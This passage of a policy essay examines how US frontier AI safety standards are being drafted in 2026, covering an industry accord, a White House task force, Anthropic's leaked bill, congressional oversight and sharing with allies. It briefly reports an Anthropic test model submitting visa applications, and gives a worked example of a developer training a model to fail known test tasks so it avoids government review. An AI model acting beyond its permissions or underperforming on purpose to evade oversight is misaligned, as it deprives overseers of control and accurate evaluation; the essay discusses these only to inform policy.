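- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
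- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports

Outside audits are a real concession from Meta, whose main policy statement, as Pielemeier and colleagues observed, did not mention them. But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intended. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls worked as designed, even if the design let a dangerous model through.

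None of the four layers gives the government a model to test or lets it delay a release. That matches Meta's position. Zuckerberg had argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. His authorship may explain the omission, but so might the president's dislike of regulation. In the terms of Romer and Rosenthal's model, the alternative that week was no accord, so executives who wanted more could only sign or stay away.

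The accord sets no consequences for a company that breaks it. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reported that Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, criticized it for letting companies "define what counts as safety". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute considered the accord a positive step toward self-regulation that left other questions unanswered.

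A public promise can still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers, which may include breaking a promise about how they run their products. Such a case would be harder to win if the promise was vague. Duball pointed out that when the president listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

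### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October the White House created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Counting from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

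Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Clayton run a working group on the accord. Cairncross's office had also circulated the draft of the August framework. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, security breaches and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

That system gives companies a regular way to reach the task force, but mainly to report problems. It is less clear how they or anyone else can comment on its policies, and Stan's account of the charter and first meeting mentions no public comment period. The accord itself gives companies a more important opening by encouraging them to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* called this an overlooked concession by the president, and expected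 Clayton to give the companies implicit approval for a self-regulatory body. The task force would then probably issue voluntary guidance and consider whether the government needed stronger powers.

The planned Standards Authority would lack the government supervision that FINRA has from the SEC. Clayton knows that arrangement because he oversaw FINRA as chair of the SEC, and he could ask the companies to accept similar supervision. But Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported on 19 October that the task force was concentrating on using current law, and no current law gives the government a role over private AI standards like the one the SEC has over FINRA's rules.

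The task force made no new rules at its first meeting, but agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and control of AI models. Its leaders had also dealt with a first case, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. They warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

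That warning works as a crude standard because it now gives companies a reason to report incidents promptly, but it doesn't define an incident or set a deadline. Michael's reporting system will have to do both, and whoever writes its definitions will decide how much the government hears. Starting from the companies' own categories would be quicker, but officials may then miss problems that the companies don't usually record.

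### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

Anthropic had been giving lawmakers a confidential draft of a federal AI law. The public first saw it on 16 October, when Politico published a leaked copy. Lawmakers did not have to disclose that they had it, because anyone may send Congress a draft bill, and a draft has no effect unless a member introduces it and both chambers pass it.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

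These conditions would exclude some serious dangers. A model that could help hackers cause $900 million in damage, without seriously hurting anyone, would fall below the threshold. So would one that could help poison 40 people. A much larger danger might also be excluded if the government could not show that it was imminent, which is hard for a model that nobody outside the company has used. The damage and injury figures mirror those in California's AI laws, but Anthropic chose to make them conditions for blocking a model.

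Only a federal judge could block a model, and only after the Commerce Department had asked for this and proved its case. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. That omission matters, but the judge would still hear about the danger, because the department would have to prove it to win.

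The draft also required outside evaluators, but let them certify themselves. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The ban on paying for good results would not prevent this, since a developer could hire a more lenient evaluator the following year.

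In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that Anthropic's draft bill would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. It would also have overridden several state laws on frontier AI, including California's and New York's. Congress would have had to pass another law to strengthen any of this. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, but thought it better on companies' security and on the risks of automated AI research.

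This bill departed from Anthropic's published proposals. Pielemeier and colleagues summarized those proposals as calling for a new agency with explicit power to test frontier models and block a dangerous release. They also found that, of the five companies they compared, Anthropic had offered the most detail on keeping assessors independent, including by assigning them at random. The leaked draft instead gave the power to block to a court and let companies hire evaluators that had certified themselves.

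According to Hashim, Anthropic was protecting itself from an unpredictable administration. That is plausible given the June export controls, which needed no court order. The draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, but whether it would have prevented similar controls depends on how it treated export law. Court review also benefits the public by making it harder for a president to punish a critic by holding back its models. Anthropic may also have thought that only a weak bill could pass.

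Anthropic answered its critics within days. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, conceded that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints. Amodei's November outline came closer to what the critics wanted. It would leave more room for state laws and let the government block models. The criticism may have influenced the outline, but the outline also resembled what Anthropic had published before the leak.

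The leak served as a short, accidental comment period. Lawyers outside the company found faults in the draft within a few days, and Anthropic agreed to change at least one of them. The lawyers could find these faults because they had the full text. A summary saying that the bill required independent evaluations and allowed the government to stop dangerous models would have been accurate, but it would have left out most of what they objected to.

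### Speed and expertise against independence

The best arguments for letting companies write the first draft are speed and expertise. Zuckerberg's accord took about a week, while NIST's misuse guidelines seem to have stalled in draft and the European code came out late. A standard may be useless if several new generations of models come out before it does. Developers also know which tests work and which safeguards are practical, as their comments on the European code showed.

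But the companies drafted the accord quickly partly because they left out the hard questions. It doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before a company holds it back, or what makes an auditor independent. NIST and the European drafters spent much of their time on such questions. Companies that tried to answer them in detail might also need months, especially if Meta and Anthropic had to agree.

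A company can also be expert at building models without knowing which harms the public cares about most. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the companies, left to themselves, to measure whether AI can improve itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical abilities are, and whether people can control it. National security officials would probably add leaks of classified information, and civil society groups would add leaks of personal data. The council therefore wanted a self-regulatory body to include companies that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups, which could object publicly if the body ignored their advice.

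Competitors have objected as well. Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models for businesses, responded to the leading developers' calls for regulation with a post on who gets to define the rules for AI. Pielemeier and colleagues cited the post as an example of pushback. A smaller developer can fairly raise this question even if it accepts that frontier models are dangerous. The first version of a standard might not require it to undergo an evaluation, but the next version could, using definitions and tests designed around its competitors' models. Cohere also has a commercial interest in the answer, as do the three founders of the Standards Authority.

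Civil society groups have gone further in their objections. On 16 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed its work on the standards body, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders. They asked that any law let the government, not AI companies, set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They argued that voluntary transparency will extend only as far as the companies allow. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

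The letter is persuasive about who should make the final decision. A company that can leave a standards body, choose its own auditor or ignore a pledge is unlikely to hold back a valuable model for long while its competitors release theirs. Anthropic's draft bill also supports the signatories' case, because even a company known for wanting regulation wrote a law that would have made its own models hard to block.

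But the letter doesn't settle who should write the first draft. The government could set a binding standard and still copy most of it from a company, particularly if the office in charge had as few staff as CAISI. The dispute over Anthropic's bill suggests that publishing an alternative draft is a practical safeguard. Critics could quickly identify specific protections that Anthropic had left out because Obernolte and Trahan had already published their own bill. The accord's signatories had about a week to work out what was missing, with no published alternative for comparison.

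## What legislators and allied governments get to see

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing the White House's draft framework. Fortune (2026) cited a Politico report that the three companies submitted their edits late that month. No member of Congress is publicly known to have read the draft or the finished text. Allied governments may know just as little, but they are less likely to object publicly.

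### Writing a law around an unseen standard

Congress needs the framework to check how officials use the powers it gave them, and to decide what a new law should add. The FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. The director of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, now decides which models the White House framework covers, and several offices share the review. To hand that work to civilians, Congress would need to know who does it now, how many testers they have and what they have promised the companies. For instance, the June order requires confidentiality terms, so a law that made test results public could contradict promises officials have made.

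The definition of a covered model could cause more trouble. If the law's definition were narrower than the framework's, a developer could comply fully with the law and still face an NSA review that Congress thought it had replaced.

Deadlines can also conflict. Suppose Congress wanted to write the existing 30-day review into law and, relying on press accounts, counted the 30 days back from public release. Under the order, the government's 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model. If the partners get it 20 days before the public does, the framework's review runs from 50 to 20 days before release, while the law's review covers the last 30 days. A developer that followed both would have to give the government access for 50 days, even though Congress meant to change nothing. A careful drafter would catch this mistake because the order is public, but couldn't catch a similar one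 involving a clause that appears only in the unpublished framework.

Companies that have read the framework also have an advantage when they lobby Congress. They can tell a legislator that a proposed clause duplicates the framework or conflicts with it, and the legislator has no way to check.

Congress can still write a law without the framework. A statute overrides a voluntary framework, and Congress might do better to start afresh than to copy a text that three companies edited. But it would still need the framework to plan the change from the voluntary system to a statutory one. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors may soon have to reintroduce it, and could revise it if they had the framework by then.

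### Letters and hearings in 2026

Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, the day before the White House showed the finished text to companies. Their letter contained nine requests (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). They asked who decides that a model is too dangerous, under what legal authority, and how a company can challenge the decision. They also asked how officials record informal demands that a developer change its model. They gave the administration 30 days to send an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

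The senators argued that officials who use authority delegated by Congress must keep Congress fully informed. That is a good argument about the June export controls, which rest on a statute, but a weaker one about the framework, because the order behind it does not invoke any delegated authority.

Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose members can receive classified briefings. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) publicized the same letter. Either the committee had not received these answers, or Warner wanted them made public.

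Two months later, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal were still asking what the government tests for and what happens when a model fails. Gold reported that their letter focused on industry's influence over the framework. *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* (李丹, 2026) reports that the senators asked for every draft of the June order, records of meetings and messages with companies, and a 31-item questionnaire that the National Cyber Director's office had reportedly sent to industry, and the replies. They also asked whether officials had consulted independent evaluators, consumer groups, infrastructure operators or academics. They set a deadline of 19 October.

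The senators' letter describes an early plan much stricter than the leaked May draft. Under the early plan, the government would have tested models for 60 days, a limited group would then have used them for 75 days, and the government could have blocked a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The senators wrote that the plan became voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and that the review shrank from 90 days to 30 after Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk reportedly complained to the president. If this is right, the companies gained more from making the plan voluntary than from shortening the review. But the senators were relying on press reports, and the records they requested would be stronger evidence.

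The administration has not publicly answered either letter. Marcus reported that Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced some records, but no senator is publicly known to have received as much.

Letters to companies have worked slightly better. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August about cybersecurity incidents involving its models and got a reply on 31 August. The reply revealed security errors but did not include the logs he had requested. In a second letter, he called the reply "insufficient" (Office of Representative Greg Casar, 2026).

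Congress has held some hearings. According to FedScoop, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took senators' questions on 3 June, the day after the president signed the order. Within a week, Warren asked the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee for another hearing with Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Bessent also testified in the House on 15 September. Earlier in the year, Axios reported a closed, bipartisan briefing on frontier AI for the House Homeland Security Committee, but the speaker was Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company the committee might want to regulate.

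Republicans have also asked questions. In August, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Bessent about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and recommended better security for unreleased models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee, joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in urging Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on superintelligence, to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). But no Republican committee chair is publicly known to have demanded the framework itself, and in 2026 the chairs were the ones who could have compelled an answer.

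### What a chair can do that other members can't

Any member of Congress can write to a department, but officials generally have no legal duty to answer. In 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that individual members, including a committee's senior minority member, have no oversight authority unless their chamber or committee gives it to them. Departments often reply anyway to keep the member's goodwill.

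Minority members can also use a lesser-known 1928 law, which requires agencies to provide information requested by any seven members of the House Oversight Committee or any five members of its Senate counterpart. It is uncertain whether members can enforce the law in court. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington let House Democrats sue over records of a Trump hotel lease, but they later dropped the case and the Supreme Court vacated the ruling.

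A single member can also ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, whether a document is a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies must send rules, including some guidance, to both chambers before the rules take effect. In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey obtained an opinion from the office that bank regulators' guidance on risky corporate loans was a rule they should have submitted to Congress. The administration could reply that a voluntary framework affects nobody's rights, or that no agency issued it. The senators' August letter mentioned neither option.

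A committee chair can schedule hearings, direct the committee's investigators and, under many committees' rules, issue subpoenas alone. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that in November 2026, three Republican-led House committees had scheduled a transcribed interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang for 1 December, as part of an inquiry into export controls. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, could only call for a classified briefing and sworn testimony on the same subject. Meanwhile, Lutnick had come off the witness list for a Senate Banking hearing.

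Subpoenas work slowly against officials. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and questioned him in June 2021, after the president he served had left office. Developers could release several generations of AI models in that time. The administration might also claim executive privilege, which protects some of the president's communications, although that claim would be harder to defend for a text that officials had already gone through with company staff.

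A committee might therefore do better to subpoena OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their July copies and edits, but the president has made that harder too. Associated Press' *Blumenthal asks Trump to rescind order he called 'mob-boss' tactic* (2026) reported that an order of 20 November tells federal contractors to consult the administration about lawmakers' inquiries. In a letter published by the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), Blumenthal and Representative Jamie Raskin wrote that contractors who answer Congress without approval could lose their contracts, and that this threat amounts to criminal witness intimidation. This is how opponents read the order, but a company that sells AI to the government would have to take the risk of losing contracts seriously.

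The letter cites a more orderly precedent from the 1970s, when a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for records of national security wiretaps and the Justice Department sued to stop the company from handing them over. In 1976 the appeals court in Washington told the two sides to negotiate before it would rule.

Classified briefings are quicker if officials agree to give them. Members of Congress don't need security clearances, though their staff do. A briefing could cover the hacking benchmark, but members could not repeat what they heard. Attending might therefore leave a critic less able to speak publicly. The White House described the framework as unclassified, so classification is no reason to keep it from ordinary members.

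Congress can also attach conditions to money. In December 2025 it withheld a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon turned over unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. It could hold back part of the National Cyber Director's budget until it receives the seven pages. Both chambers would have to agree and the president would have to sign, so Congress usually puts such conditions in a bill he wants. Congress could depend even less on the executive by paying for its own source of evidence. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test advanced models.

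Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Senator Richard Blumenthal will then chair the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, according to his office's *Blumenthal Sends Warning to Targets of Investigations into Crypto Corruption, Immigration Abuses* (2026). He could turn the requests in his October letter into subpoenas within weeks.

### Reasons to keep Congress out

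Officials have some good reasons to keep an early draft from Congress. They need to try out ideas they may soon abandon, and a leak could start a partisan fight over a rough proposal. Members might press for softer terms to help a donor or a company in their state. They also have their own interests in the result. The Center for American Progress imagined officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election, as a trusted partner, while excluding its Democratic counterpart. The example was a warning about the president, but members of a congressional committee that influenced the list of trusted partners could favor their own party in the same way.

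These objections are much weaker once the text is finished. Staff from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft have seen the framework, so it is hard to argue that the danger lies in showing it to a few committee chairs. A legislator deciding whether a law is necessary would also reasonably want to read the framework that the law might replace. This holds even though, as the administration could point out, the framework is voluntary and Congress can pass a law at any time.

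### The June controls outside the United States

The June order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models gave allied governments an early indication of what the framework might mean for them. According to HSF Kramer, it was the US government's first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The senators' letter shows that the order also applied to foreign employees inside the United States. Nothing in the public accounts suggests an exception for allies, so a British hospital's security team was in the same position as a Chinese company.

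Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, which could make the next restriction worse for people abroad. In June, Anthropic couldn't tell who was foreign, so American customers also lost the models and had good reason to want them back quickly. If Anthropic can now separate users by nationality, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and the government would face less pressure at home to lift the order. Companies with staff in several countries would also have to stop American teams from passing the model's output to foreign colleagues.

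The five senators worried that foreign customers would switch to Chinese models, and noted that the share price of one Chinese lab on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June order. One share price is weak evidence that customers moved, but buyers who need a reliable service have a reason to keep a second supplier. Reddy made a related point from India in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, connecting the American reviews to "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to use AI without depending on another government's permission.

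### What allies have been told

The public doesn't know whether the framework stops a company from giving its model or test results to a foreign government. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as an open question. When Axios asked in August, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond, so it is unclear whether either had been briefed confidentially.

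Britain's AI Security Institute has the most at stake in what the White House tells allied governments about the framework. It tests models before release under its own arrangements with developers, and in late 2024 it worked with CAISI's predecessor to test one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. There is no public account of what the White House has told the institute.

Even if the framework has no clause on foreign governments, other rules could limit what they see. Results from a classified benchmark would probably be classified too, so officials could share them only with governments cleared to receive them. The framework also limits how a developer's own staff use a model during the government's review, so a tester in London would probably face limits during those weeks too. The Commerce Department could still impose export controls after a company had agreed to share.

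A developer might be free to give the British institute a separate copy before the American review begins, but it would be taking a risk if it hadn't read the framework or if the framework were vague on this point.

### What sharing would gain and what it could cost

Allied testers can find dangers that American testers miss. Suppose American testers have a 60 percent chance of finding a serious flaw and British testers, working independently, have a 50 percent chance. Together they have an 80 percent chance of finding it. If the British repeat the American tests, the chance stays close to 60 percent. Allies would therefore gain most from knowing what the Americans had tested and where they had found little, so that allied testers could look elsewhere.

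Compatible rules would also save work. The European code requires companies to assess four specified risks, including cyberattacks, while the American order provides only for testing hacking ability. If European officials could read the framework, they could judge whether an American review meets any of their code's requirements. A developer might then run one set of hacking tests for both governments, though it would still need separate tests for the other three risks.

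Leakage is the most serious objection. In April 2026 the White House science office warned that foreign groups, mainly based in China, were "distilling" American models on an industrial scale, using the models' answers to train cheaper copies. A letter about the warning, released by the Office of Representative Bob Latta, recommends identity checks, monitoring and rapid cancellation of access for anyone given these models for defense. Bessent told the House in September that Chinese firms distill closed American models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The danger grows with each new group that can use an unreleased model, and it would be far worse if they held its weights. The risk of theft justifies restricting models, and perhaps detailed test results, but not the text of the standard, because nobody can distill a model from seven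 pages of procedure.

Commercial rivalry is harder to dismiss, because several allies have AI companies of their own, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. An official who sees an unreleased American model could tell a domestic company what to expect. The European Commission can also now fine companies under the AI Act, and it might use a bad American test result as evidence against the developer. A developer that expected this would be less open with the American testers, which would make their review worse.

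The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada requires companies to disclose details of AI models only during government investigations, according to Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026). In July, Warren accused large AI companies of lobbying to limit disclosure further. She wanted regulators in all three countries to have access to key information without opening a formal investigation. Further limits could make it hard for a Canadian regulator to obtain test results, even if the White House framework allowed sharing.

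### Which allies have a stronger claim

The United States has tried ranking its allies before, in the AI diffusion rule that President Biden's administration published in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced chips and model weights. A small group of close allies would have faced almost no restrictions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Poland, a member of both NATO and the European Union, objected to being placed in the middle group. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before it took effect.

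A single ranking of allies works badly for safety standards because governments need different things. Whether an ally sees test results should depend mainly on whether it can protect them and add tests of its own. Whether it can read the standard should depend more on whether it regulates the same models, or whether its people will lose access to a model when the United States restricts it.

| Government | Strongest claim | Main reason | Main objection |
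|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Test results and early access to models | Experienced government testers and a long history of sharing intelligence | Another place from which a model could leak |
| European Union | The text of the framework | Its AI Act applies to the same models | It can fine the companies whose results it reads |
| Canada | The text, and warning of restrictions | Close business ties and shared intelligence | It has a competing developer, and less testing capacity than Britain |
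| India | Warning of restrictions | Many businesses and users rely on American models | Weaker arrangements for sharing secrets |

Britain has the best case for seeing models because it can offer something in return. The European Union has a better case for reading the framework than for receiving classified results, and its officials could use the text without access to an unreleased model. Advance warning of restrictions is the easiest information to share widely. Even a day's notice in June would have given hospitals and banks abroad time to switch to another model, though it would also have given an adversary a day to use the model that officials were trying to cut off.

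## Ways to share a draft more evenly

Showing a draft safety standard to everyone it affects takes time, and some details could help attackers or let developers cheat on the tests. Governments have found partial solutions to these problems in other fields, and most of them would work for AI.

### What wide access could cost

The Next Web noted that publishing the August framework could show adversaries what the government checks, but that they would learn little from the review's procedure. In a 30 October letter to Protect Democracy, the government warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny. It withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information and said it could not reasonably separate any part for release. In August, though, the White House had described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified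 the text since then, or it may contain a few classified details.

Test questions need more protection than the rest of a standard, because a developer that has seen the tasks in a hacking test can train its model to fail them and so avoid a review. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, a model needs a review if it completes at least 60 percent, and a developer's model can complete 70 percent, or 140. If the developer knows 40 of the tasks and trains the model to fail them all, the model loses about 28 successes. It then scores about 112, or 56 percent, and avoids the review. NIST plans to hold back test material on its new platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

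The June order gave officials 60 days to finish the framework, which was too short for a 90-day comment period like the one for NIST's newest draft. But they could have published the draft when they gave it to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sent in their edits late in July, and set the same deadline for everyone. Officials would then have needed extra time only to read the other comments.

### A public text with a classified annex

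Officials can put a standard's definitions, duties and deadlines in a public text, and its test questions and exact passing scores in an annex for people with security clearances. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had a classified annex. The framework that accompanied the memorandum, the U.S. Government's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, was public, even though it governed the use of AI in national security systems.

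Export controls are an older precedent. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that these controls have used public thresholds for decades while the government kept its assessment methods classified. For example, US rules control many products with encryption keys longer than 56 bits. A company can check the key length of its own product without learning which codes the government can break.

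Export controls are a better precedent for publishing a finished threshold than for sharing a draft. The Congressional Research Service compared the June order's approach to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Those countries publish their control lists but negotiate them in private. The Commerce Department also takes advice on export controls from technical committees whose members need security clearances. Many of those members come from industry, so some companies get an early say there too.

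A good numerical threshold is harder to find for AI. President Biden's AI diffusion rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers can measure computing power before training begins, but De Mooy warned that they can stay just below a limit, use more efficient methods, or add dangerous abilities after training with little extra computing. She would use a threshold only to decide which models need a closer look, and use classified tests to decide the rest.

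Companies design products around public thresholds. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips to China based partly on how fast the chips exchange data with other chips, and set the limit at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a chip that exchanged data at 400. A year later the department replaced that measure with others. A public threshold for AI models would need similar revisions, which officials could make faster if the original text set a date for them.

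Officials could defeat the design by moving policy choices into the annex. If the public text covers models with "significant" hacking ability and only the annex defines that word, a developer without clearances is no better off. A useful safeguard is De Mooy's test that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review the model.

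### Releasing a draft to everyone at once

A government can give every affected company the same draft at the same time. The SEC has required something similar of listed companies since 2000. Under its Regulation FD, a company that deliberately tells selected investors something important must tell the public simultaneously.

If a draft is too sensitive to publish, officials can let people read it in a "lock-up". On the day of Canada's federal budget, journalists and outside groups read the document in closed rooms for several hours and can't communicate with anyone outside until the finance minister presents it. For an AI standard, each developer could send two people to read the same pages for the same length of time. The White House meetings in August had some of these features, including a ban on photographs, but officials chose who could come.

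Deciding who is affected is the hard part. Officials know the leading developers but may not know about a startup whose next model will reach the threshold, so a lock-up should let companies register themselves. Small companies would still have to pay for travel and perhaps a lawyer. Publishing the draft avoids both problems.

Publishing a draft can waste more people's time than sharing it privately if the government changes its mind. After the diffusion rule came out, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* advised AI developers, chipmakers and data center companies to start planning for it, because the law firm expected enough of the rule to survive. The rule never took effect. A private draft would have misled fewer companies, but those outside the consultation would have had less time to prepare if the rule had survived.

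Simultaneous release is also easy to evade. Officials can describe the draft to a favored company by phone a week earlier, or settle the main terms in a discussion paper that only a few companies see. A rule on equal access therefore needs to cover summaries and outlines, and it works best alongside a record of who met whom.

### A public log of meetings and edits

A useful log would give the date of each meeting, the people present and the clauses they discussed, with any written edits attached. Logs that list only names and dates, like those the financial agencies kept after 2010, show who had access but little about what those people asked for.

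After the White House's regulatory office reviews a significant rule, Executive Order 12866 already requires the agency to identify the substantive changes made since it submitted its draft, including those the office suggested. Officials could do the same for changes that companies suggest. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, three developers jointly edited a draft of the August framework. If officials had kept a record of those edits, outsiders would know which ones reached the final text.

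Requests for documents are a poor substitute for sharing a draft. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reported that the government's backlog of requests hit a record in fiscal year 2025, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. Protect Democracy sued and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration still refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

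A log takes little effort to keep, but it could make companies less candid, because a developer may not want competitors to read about a weakness in its security. The developer could file a public version of its edits and a confidential explanation, as companies often do in other regulatory proceedings. Officials could also wait to publish the log until the draft comes out, which would keep early discussions private only until then.

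People can keep their influence on a draft out of a log by exerting it before the log begins. In 2003 congressional auditors found that the White House's regulatory office believed it had the most influence during informal reviews, before an agency formally submitted its draft. The office did not think agencies had to disclose changes made at that stage. For an AI standard, the log should begin when officials first discuss the plan with a company, even if nobody has written a draft.

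### Written reasons for accepting or rejecting comments

Agencies already have to answer significant comments on binding rules, and officials could choose to do the same for voluntary standards. ISO, the international standards organization, uses a simple table. Commenters fill in the clause they object to, the problem and the wording they want, and the committee records its answer in the last column, so anyone with the table can see what happened to each request.

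Answering every request would take a lot of staff time. The first draft of the European code of practice drew 354 submissions. If each contained ten requests and an official spent 15 minutes answering each request, the answers would take 885 hours, or a little over four weeks for a team of five. Many requests would be duplicates, so officials could group them and finish sooner. A large agency could manage this workload, but it would be a serious burden for an office as small as CAISI.

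An official can follow the procedure without answering a difficult objection, by writing "noted" next to it. A better rule would require the official to name the evidence behind a rejection and publish the answers with the next draft, while commenters can still reply. The rule should also cover edits proposed in private meetings, because otherwise officials would have to justify how they responded to a university's letter but not to the companies they met every week.

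### Paying and clearing outside reviewers

Some people who could challenge a developer's arguments lack the funding to spend time on them, and others can't see classified material. California addresses the funding problem in utility regulation by letting groups that represent customers claim back their expenses if they contribute substantially to a decision. The utilities pay, then recover the money from customers. A similar fund for AI standards could pay university researchers or consumer groups to review drafts, although groups that depend on reimbursement have to cover their expenses first.

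Security clearances can let more people read secret drafts, but they don't ensure that those people represent a balance of interests. Under the Trade Act of 1974, American trade officials consult outside advisers who can read confidential negotiating texts. The Washington Post counted 566 of these advisers in 2014 and found that about 85 percent came from companies or trade groups. A similar panel for AI standards would need to reserve seats for people from outside the industry.

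The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a different source of outside expertise: federally funded research centers, which the Defense Department would appoint as independent assessors. It objects that under the June order the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The research centers, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for a government sponsor. There are 42, sponsored by 12 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*.

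The centers would assess the government's evaluation standards, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal compares this with FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. Under FedRAMP, companies often pay their own assessors, whereas the research centers would have no financial stake in whether a model is covered. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another layer of assessment takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

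That makes the centers independent of AI developers, but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and pays for much of their other work. The assessors are therefore better placed to find a technical flaw in a benchmark than to resist a decision the department badly wants. Consumer groups and academics would still need to question the policy itself.

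Reviewers can also develop new conflicts of interest. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's frontier AI law, lists one writer who has since moved to Anthropic and one adviser who has moved to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either move affected the report, but a panel with access to secret drafts could require a waiting period before its members join a company the draft covers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

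### An emergency rule with an expiry date

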